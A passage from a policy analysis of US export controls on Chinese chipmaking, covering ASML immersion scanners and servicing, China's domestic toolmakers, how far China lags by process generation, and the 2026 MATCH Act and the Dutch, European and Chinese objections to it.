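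The commission may still have been right that repairs are a weak point. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) cites a manufacturing expert who says ASML's machines need maintenance from the company about every six months. CNAS estimates that China's immersion scanners would deteriorate significantly within a year without this maintenance, but could run for up to 30 years with it. These estimates assume that Chinese engineers could not learn to do the work themselves. Fujian Jinhua's collapse in 2018 suggests they would struggle at first, but that company was still installing its equipment, whereas SMIC has run immersion scanners for years.

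### China's own machines

China has become less dependent on foreign chipmaking tools, though its own toolmakers started with a very small share of the market. The House Select Committee reports that their share of the world market rose from 1.3% in 2020 to 3.2% in 2023, and their share of the Chinese market rose from 6% to 14%. Allen gives a lower domestic share for 2023, 9.6%, and cites an estimate of 15% from the investment research firm Bernstein. By any of these estimates, Chinese fabs were still buying at least 85% of their equipment from abroad.

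Most of the Chinese tools were for older nodes, and few were for lithography. That began to change in July 2026, when the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna started producing immersion lithography scanners. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. The company brought together engineers from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up affiliated with a Huawei-backed toolmaker.

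Those 25 machines over two years compare with about 90 that China bought from ASML in 2024 alone. A source told Reuters that the Chinese scanner needed more testing and remained far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase warned that making a handful of machines is different from making ones that fabs can use for mass production, where alignment, speed and reliability matter over thousands of wafers.

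The news came a month after the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make immersion scanners on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. That forecast could still turn out to be right, because five scanners a year is not commercial scale, although ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents the start of production as an embarrassment for it. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) reports an even later date, 2038, for the first viable Chinese scanner capable of 7 nm production. It also notes that Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the resist that immersion scanners use, so a fab with a Chinese scanner would probably still depend on foreign chemicals.

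China is further from making commercial EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype, but CNAS wrote that it would not be commercially viable before 2030. Khan's 2021 estimate that a commercial machine would take China at least ten years is still plausible. The optics are among the hardest parts to replace. ASML says in its annual report that it would effectively have to stop doing business without its optics supplier, Zeiss.

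### Is the United States two generations ahead?

The answer depends on the measure. Counted in process generations, China was as far behind in late 2026 as it was in March 2021. The main nodes since the mid-2010s have been 16/14, 10, 7, 5, 3 and 2 nm. In March 2021 SMIC's best process was 14 nm and the best foreign one was 5 nm, three steps ahead. By late 2026 both sides had advanced two steps, SMIC to N+3, which belongs with the 7 nm processes, and TSMC to 2 nm.

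SMIC's gap with TSMC and Samsung had narrowed by the summer of 2022, when news of its first 7 nm chips came out. TSMC and Samsung were then selling 5 nm chips, and Samsung had just begun making 3 nm ones, so SMIC was only one or two steps behind. SMIC spent the next four years improving its 7 nm process while its competitors moved on to 3 and 2 nm.

This pattern is some of the best evidence that withholding EUV worked. SMIC advanced quickly as long as immersion scanners were good enough, and slowed at about the point where other chipmakers had switched to EUV. It might have slowed there anyway, since Intel also had great trouble at around this stage without facing export controls. But SMIC had ordered an EUV machine in 2018 and would surely have tried to use it.

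Other ways of counting give different answers:

| What counts | Best Chinese | Best foreign | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commercial chip, March 2021 | 14 nm | 5 nm | 3 |
| First commercial chip, late 2026 | 7 nm class (N+3) | 2 nm | 3 |
| The same, if N+3 counts as 5 nm | 5 nm | 2 nm | 2 |
| Established high-volume production, late 2026 | 7 nm class | 3 nm | 2 |
| Competitive cost, late 2026 | Perhaps 14 nm | 2 nm | 5 |
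| Factories in the United States, March 2021 | 14 nm | Intel 10 nm, similar to TSMC's 7 nm | 2 |
| Factories in the United States, late 2026 | 7 nm class | Intel 18A, counted as 2 nm | 3 |

The row on cost is the least certain, because SMIC does not publish its costs. N+3 costs more than TSMC's equivalent, so it would not qualify as competitive. A reasonable guess for SMIC's best competitive process is 14 nm, because the whole industry used immersion scanners at that node.

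American factories' lead over Chinese ones has grown since 2021 mainly because Intel caught up with TSMC, which the export controls did not cause. Node names are a poor guide to this gap. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* reports that SMIC's N+3 process is 38% behind Intel's 18A in transistor density. Intel's process is therefore about 1.6 times as dense, which is less than the doubling traditionally expected from one generation, so by density alone SMIC would be less than one generation behind. But Intel's transistors are also faster and more efficient, and Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* concludes that N+3 does not compete with 18A or with TSMC's 3 and 2 nm processes.

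SMIC's lag behind TSMC may be better measured in years than in node names. TSMC began volume production at 7 nm in 2018, four years before SMIC's 7 nm chips appeared. TSMC introduced N6 in 2020, about five years before Huawei released a phone with a processor made on SMIC's N+3 process. A five-year lead is about two generations, which is what the commission wanted.

The gap is smaller when measured by finished products. IT之家 reports that Bernstein estimated the Kirin 9050 Pro was about three years behind Apple's phone processors, compared with four years for Huawei's previous chip. A three-year gap would be below the commission's target. However, the estimate reflects Huawei's skill in design and stacking as well as SMIC's process, and Huawei does not plan to use stacking in its AI processors for several years. According to 吕, the first to have it will be the Ascend 990, which comes after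 the models due in 2028 and 2029.

All of these counts of generations leave out quantity. A country that can make a few thousand advanced chips ranks the same as one that makes millions, although the second can train far larger AI systems. China is much further behind in production capacity than these counts suggest.

### Did the controls make China more self-reliant?

Critics argue that the controls gave China a reason to replace American technology. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, another CSIS report, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich write that broad American controls "turbocharged" China's efforts to do without American tools. They argue that Chinese fabs came to see American suppliers as unreliable and began to replace American products on their production lines with Chinese, Japanese or European ones. In their account, American toolmakers then lose revenue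 they would have spent on research, and eventually lose their technical lead. The report recommends that the United States limit further unilateral controls and offer allies incentives to join multilateral ones.

Allen replies that China's drive for self-reliance predates the American controls. A government plan from 2006 already called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. The 2015 roadmap for *Made in China 2025*, an industrial programme, set targets for China to make its own immersion scanners before 2025 and EUV scanners before 2030. The current period of American controls began in April 2018, with those on the telecommunications company ZTE. The Chinese toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the October 2022 rule.

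Each side has a funder with an interest in the question. Applied Materials and another American toolmaker, Onto Innovation, paid for the report by Reinsch and colleagues. RAND, headed by the former commissioner Jason Matheny, supported Allen's report.

China published its ambition years before the export controls, so the controls cannot have created it. But Allen agrees that they made China try harder. His best example is the Chinese memory maker YMTC, which began removing American technology from its supply chain in 2019 with a team of more than 800 people from the company and its suppliers. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time. It was reacting to what had happened to ZTE and to what might happen next.

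YMTC's case supports the critics' claim that controls on one company make others look for new suppliers. It also helps the other side, because it suggests that relaxing the controls would not reverse the process. YMTC acted because it feared future rules, and no American president can promise what the next one will do. Ma's article on SMIC, in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quotes industry observers who call the switch to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. State media has an obvious reason to print this, but Allen reaches much the same conclusion about equipment.

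It is less clear whether trying harder led to faster progress. Allen collected figures on research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. Their spending grew very quickly both before and after the controls, but the growth rate has fallen somewhat since 2021. It would be expected to rise if the October 2022 rule had set off a boom. However, his data leave out Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which do not publish their figures and are among the companies most likely to have expanded in response.

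Comparing industries is not much more conclusive. China came to dominate solar cells, and the machines that make them, without American export controls to spur it on. In chips, Bernstein projected in 2024 that China would probably beat its 2015 targets for design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. Allen thinks technical difficulty explains these results better than the presence or absence of controls. That is probably right for scanners, since China missed its official target for making its own immersion scanners despite being able to buy them for most of the past decade.

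The controls also help and hurt Chinese toolmakers. They bring in customers who would otherwise have bought American tools, but since October 2022 they have cut off American parts and expertise. The rise in Chinese toolmakers' domestic market share, from 6% to 14% in three years, reflects both effects, as well as subsidies and a surge in demand. No available data separates these causes. A fair test would track Chinese toolmakers' share of sales over several years, for tools that the United States restricted and for similar ones that it did not.

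CNAS accepts that China will pursue self-reliance whatever the United States does, but argues that restrictions can still slow that effort. China has a limited number of experienced lithography engineers. If ASML stopped maintaining its machines there, some of those engineers would have to keep old scanners running instead of developing new ones.

### Did American toolmakers lose sales?

The toolmakers did not lose sales overall in the years for which figures exist. Allen found that the Chinese revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figures are partly estimates. The same was broadly true of ASML and the main Japanese toolmakers.

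From 2022 to 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to Chinese companies on US restricted lists at the time of sale fell by 56%, to $786 million, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. This implies a drop of about $1 billion, or roughly 2% of the toolmakers' combined worldwide revenue. Over the same period, ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to such companies more than tripled. In 2024, ASML sold them $2.98 billion of equipment and Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion.

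Only Tokyo Electron's share of these sales is good evidence for the critics, because the company competes directly with the American firms. ASML mostly sells scanners, which no American company could have supplied. Even some of Tokyo Electron's sales would have happened anyway, since the number of restricted companies was growing and sales to an existing customer count as soon as that customer is added to a list.

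American firms also found other Chinese customers. Lam Research's sales to companies on restricted lists at the time of sale fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Its sales to the wider group of companies on those lists by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion, so most of its growth came from buyers the US government had not yet restricted.

Toolmakers could also still make some sales to listed companies. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, and the rest were pending or returned without a decision. Another made 66 applications, of which BIS approved 39 and denied five. The House Select Committee thinks the approved equipment was very likely not advanced.

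Toolmakers' executives, who have a reason to reassure investors, have said that losing China would not hurt them much in the long run. Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, argued that if China could not expand, chipmakers would build the fabs somewhere else, after perhaps "a temporary hiccup". KLA's chief executive made the same point about his customers, as Khan and Flynn had predicted.

The clearest loss was to American factories. Allen compared the three American firms' equipment sales to China with all US exports of such equipment to China. In 2016 the sales were 1.1 times the exports, so nearly all the equipment shipped from the United States. By 2024 they were 3.1 times the exports, so about two-thirds came from plants in other countries. Industry sources told CSIS that companies had originally moved production partly as a legal way to avoid rules that applied only to goods shipped from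 the United States. Some Chinese customers now insist that their equipment ship from outside the United States, with no American citizens in the supply chain.

The revenue figures may also make the controls look better than they are, because a fab that bought its 2027 equipment in 2024 will not need to buy it in 2027. The House Select Committee's data end in early 2025, before most of the resulting drop in sales would appear. If American toolmakers' sales to China fall over the next few years, it will be hard to tell how much of the decline comes from stockpiling and how much from customers who have switched permanently to Chinese or Japanese tools.

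## Why are ArF immersion machines still in dispute in 2026?

In December 2026 ASML could still sell immersion scanners to Chinese fabs, because the Dutch government controlled only the more accurate models and judged licence applications case by case. A group of American legislators wanted a policy of refusing licences for nearly all of China, which is close to what the commission had asked for in 2021. Their bill, the MATCH Act, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies 150 days to adopt the same policy. After that, the US government would restrict those countries' machines itself. As of 8 December Congress had not passed the bill, and it was unclear whether it would do so before 2027.

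### What the MATCH Act would do

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April 2026, with co-sponsors from both parties. As introduced, the bill would stop sales of certain machines to the whole of China. These include every immersion scanner, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", and several kinds of deposition and etching tool. Foreign-owned fabs already in China are exempt, so Samsung could buy scanners for its present factory there but not for a new one.

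The bill would also ban the supply of anything under US jurisdiction to advanced Chinese fabs, Chinese toolmakers and any factory owned by one of five companies: Huawei, SMIC, the chip manufacturer Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Even an ordinary etching tool for SMIC's oldest production line would be banned. Lawmakers hope this will stop the five companies from buying equipment for older plants and then moving it to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

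In the earlier example, two hypothetical Chinese fabs each order an NXT:1980i, one to make 14 nm processors and the other to make only 28 nm chips for cars. In 2026 the car-chip fab can probably get its scanner with a Dutch licence. Under the MATCH Act neither fab could, and the commission's proposal would have had the same result in 2021.

US officials would have 60 days to list the machines and factories concerned, and 90 days to brief Congress on their talks with allies. By day 150 they would have to certify that every allied supplier had adopted matching controls, or name the countries that had not. If the bill became law on 31 December 2026, the 150-day deadline would fall on 30 May 2027. Officials could extend it once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to comply.

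The US government would have to claim jurisdiction over machines from each country that had not complied. It could do so if a machine contained any controlled American parts, or any chip designed or made with American technology. BIS used the same legal grounds in 2023 and 2024 but exempted countries with controls of their own. Under the bill, the government could also act less directly, by restricting what foreign toolmakers may do with essential components from the United States. This would seriously threaten ASML, because the lasers in its immersion scanners come from Cymer, its subsidiary in San Diego.

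### The NXT:1965i

The bill's phrase about overlay would settle an argument over the NXT:1965i, an older immersion scanner that ASML has revived. The scanner isn't accurate enough to fall under Dutch export controls, which start at an overlay of 2.40 nm, so ASML can sell it to a Chinese fab without a Dutch licence. Critics see this as a loophole, because a fab that can't get the better machine may manage with this one.

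How well the NXT:1965i would work depends on which layers it prints. Poor alignment would spoil more of the output on the finest layers of a 7 nm chip, but by the American Enterprise Institute's count, only a dozen or so layers of such a chip need several exposures. A fab with both kinds of scanner could print the coarser layers on the NXT:1965i and keep its better machines for the fine ones. This could increase the fab's output of advanced chips even if the older model printed none of their critical layers.

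The immediate benefit to China is probably small, since a shortage of scanners does not seem to limit its production of AI processors. The NXT:1965i would matter more if Chinese fabs could no longer replace or repair their better machines.

"Loophole" may also be the wrong word. ASML complies with the Dutch rule when it sells a scanner that the rule leaves out, and the government presumably knew when it set the limit at 2.40 nm that some older models would fall outside it. The disagreement is over whether the controls should depend on a scanner's accuracy. The commission's proposal named ArF immersion scanners without setting an accuracy limit.

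### How the House and Senate versions differ

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) names the same machines as the House bill and has the same deadline. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced it on 13 April with Republican James Risch and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer.

For the Foreign Affairs Committee's session on 22 April, Baumgartner proposed replacing the House version with a milder text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The committee advanced the bill that day, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

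| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 22 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Immersion scanners covered | All | All | Apparently all |
| Policy on sales | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Policy on servicing | Denial | Denial | Licence required, with no clear policy of denial |
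| US controls on an ally's machines follow | Unless officials certify that all allies have complied | If officials certify that diplomacy with that ally has failed | Unless officials certify that all allies have complied |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The substitute replaces the list of named machines with references to the Commerce Control List, a change that dropped the blanket ban on one kind of etching tool. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that the core of the bill survived this change. For immersion scanners, the substitute requires officials to ignore one technical parameter. If this is the overlay limit, as it presumably is, the NXT:1965i is still covered.

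The trigger for US controls could matter as much as the number of days. Under both House texts, the controls follow automatically unless officials certify that the allies have complied. Under the Senate text, officials must first certify that they have exhausted diplomatic channels with a country and that further delay would materially undermine national security. An administration that did not want to confront the Dutch could say that talks were continuing. The Senate bill requires it to certify one thing or the other by the deadline, but has no provision for what happens if it certifies neither.

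### Servicing the machines already in China

Servicing matters so much because Chinese companies have already bought many of the scanners they need. CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, according to *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+ that draws partly on Politico. A ban on new sales would have little effect on these companies until that stock ran out. But IO+ expects yields at Chinese fabs to deteriorate within 12 to 18 months if ASML stops maintaining their machines. This roughly matches CNAS's estimate and has the same weakness, since Chinese engineers might learn to do some of the maintenance.

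The commission had counted on repairs becoming harder, but it did not explicitly ask for limits on servicing immersion scanners. The MATCH Act would impose those limits. It defines servicing to include installation, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting, so an ASML engineer in the Netherlands would need a licence to talk a Chinese technician through a repair by phone.

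Both original bills would have refused those licences. The House substitute still requires them but applies the presumption of denial only to sales. This leaves some doubt about servicing, because officials must later certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". That phrase could refer to the presumption of denial in the preceding clause, or it could mean only that the United States and its allies treat such applications alike.

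By December, negotiators from the two chambers had apparently combined the shorter deadline with the softer rule on servicing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on Bloomberg, reports that allies would get 150 days and that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China.

How much softer the licence requirement is than a ban depends on how officials apply it. If they were as strict as they had been with ASML's earlier applications to supply its Chinese repair subsidiaries, it would work much like a ban. But they could also grant licences more freely. The Trump administration has relaxed some controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 processors to China, and it could offer servicing licences as a concession in trade talks with Beijing. A statutory policy of denial would have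 made such a concession much harder.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a complete ban on servicing could reduce revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%. Based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, ASML would lose €4.6–4.9 billion in sales. The estimate probably covers more than repairs, because ASML expects all its business in China to provide only about 20% of its 2026 revenue. Chinese fabs would have little reason to buy new scanners from a company that was not allowed to maintain them.

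### The sponsors' case

Supporters argue that American controls have a gap only the allies can close, because Dutch and Japanese toolmakers can often supply advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group in Washington, calls this "the allied gap". The Office of Rep. Goodlander's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* presents the bill's deadline as leverage for negotiations and says the bill would create a level playing field.

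Fairness to American companies is a reason to restrict Tokyo Electron's exports, because it can pick up sales that Washington forbids its US rivals to make. But no American company loses a sale when ASML ships an immersion scanner to Shanghai, so the case for banning scanners has to rest on national security.

On security, supporters can point to SMIC's 7 nm-class chips and the number of immersion scanners Chinese fabs have bought. Their weak point is that they have not shown that Chinese companies move scanners from older plants to advanced ones. Even the House Select Committee, whose chairman, John Moolenaar, co-sponsors the bill, only suspected that this was happening.

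### The objections from Europe

The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November. Prime Minister Rob Jetten and the foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, had raised it at meetings in Washington, and the foreign ministry called its extraterritorial provisions "unacceptable". The cabinet's main objection is that decisions about exporting ASML's scanners belong to the Netherlands. ASML is a Dutch company and ships the scanners from the Netherlands under Dutch licences.

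The Dutch accept some restrictions on China, but they prefer targeted controls and individual licensing decisions to a blanket refusal. They also think export controls work best when allies cooperate voluntarily. Their own cooperation has not been wholly voluntary, since American pressure came before their decisions on both EUV scanners and the NXT:1980i. The MATCH Act would apply the same pressure openly and set a deadline, so a Dutch minister could no longer present the result as an independent decision.

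The European Commission takes a similar position. In early December its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation rather than impose them unilaterally, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

European critics also accuse Washington of inconsistency, because it would stop ASML's sales while Nvidia continues to sell AI chips to China. The commission recommended much the same combination, but as part of a joint policy. A Dutch official in 2026 could easily think that Dutch companies were giving up their Chinese customers while American companies kept theirs.

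The Dutch government also fears that the bill would speed up China's development of its own machines, an argument ASML has made since at least 2021. A ban would give Shanghai Aishengna, the new Chinese maker of immersion scanners, customers who would otherwise prefer ASML. But Aishengna began making its scanners while ASML was still selling to China, so continued sales evidently do not prevent substitution, though they may slow it.

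To address substitution, the Senate bill exempts most equipment that China can already make for itself. China meets that standard if it can make enough machines to supply 75% of demand from China and other countries of concern, at a quality that foreign chipmakers would accept. But the bill lists immersion scanners by name, so a Chinese scanner that met the standard would not by itself remove them from the ban.

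### Japan and China

More Japanese than Dutch companies could lose Chinese sales, including Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron. None of the Japanese companies depends on immersion scanners as heavily as ASML does.

The bill would require Japan to change its 2023 policy, which named no country and reportedly included no presumption of denial. The bill allows other policies with "the same practical effect", so Japan could keep its neutral wording only if officials refused the licences.

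In July, China's embassy in Washington condemned the bill and two bills on AI chips. Its spokesperson, Liu Chang, said that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served no one's interest, and called on the United States to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies" (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Under its blocking rules, Beijing can forbid companies to comply with foreign laws that it considers an unjustified interference in business with China. ASML could therefore face legal action in China if it stopped servicing SMIC's scanners because of an American order, and penalties in the United States if it continued. A Dutch restriction would protect ASML somewhat better, since the company would be obeying its own government. This gives the Netherlands a practical reason to adopt the controls itself if the bill passes, however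 much it dislikes them.

### A deadline instead of an invitation

The commission and the sponsors of the MATCH Act agree that export controls fail when one supplier country stays out. The commission proposed inviting the other supplier countries to a meeting within 180 days, with no consequence if they refused. The MATCH Act would give those countries 150 days to finish putting the controls in place.

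Five months is very little time. In 2023 the Dutch government needed 177 days to get from announcing its scanner controls to enforcing them, even though it had already reached an understanding with Washington. Adding the remaining immersion scanners to the Dutch list might take about as long, since the minister can do it by order. The bill's controls on particular factories would be harder to match, because Dutch and Japanese law had no general equivalent of the American rules on end use and servicing. Both countries might need new legislation, and few parliaments pass a contested law that quickly. The 240 days in the House substitute would be more realistic but would give Chinese fabs longer to stockpile.

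The commission had counted on subsidised American factories to buy the allies' machines. The Senate bill, by contrast, endorses "positive incentives" and directs officials to brief Congress on them, but provides none.

The bill would spread the cost more evenly than the commission's plan to begin with scanners, because the US government would have to tighten controls on its own toolmakers by the same deadline. The House substitute adds that it does not direct officials to impose controls that allies do not match in practice. This clause protects American firms from a repeat of October 2022, when the US imposed controls before its allies did.

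The Dutch decision on the NXT:1980i suggests that threatening the Dutch government may work better than inviting it to cooperate. But ASML expected that decision to cost it nothing, while the ban now proposed could cost it billions of euros a year, so the Dutch government has much more reason to resist. If it did, the United States would have to enforce controls on ASML's exports without help from Dutch customs. The commission's approach avoided this problem, but it might never have produced a ban on immersion scanners.

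### Into the defence bill

The sponsors tried to get the bill through Congress by attaching it to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress has passed this defence bill every year for more than half a century, so legislators often add measures to it that might not get a vote of their own.

In June Baumgartner proposed adding the MATCH Act to the House's defence bill. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), kept the 240 days and let officials give Congress their certifications about allies in confidence. This might help an ally that was willing to refuse licences but not to say so in public, as seems to have been the case in 2023. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July while the Senate's version was stalled, MeriTalk reported. By then there were reports that the Senate's version would include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI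 chips. One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell processors to China for at least 18 months, and the other would require companies to track advanced chips abroad.

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and says House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, also supported them.

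Within days the outcome was uncertain again. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, said the MATCH Act was too broad and could slip to the following year if Congress could not make the needed changes in time. IO+ reported this on 8 December, citing Politico. Gallego still expected enough support in Congress for continued limits on advanced chip technology. If the bill were delayed, its sponsors would have to introduce it again, because unfinished bills expire when a new Congress takes office in January 2027.

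Jetten and Sjoerdsma had promised to do "everything in their power" to stop the bill. Sjoerdsma planned to go to Washington for talks about it on 9 and 10 December.
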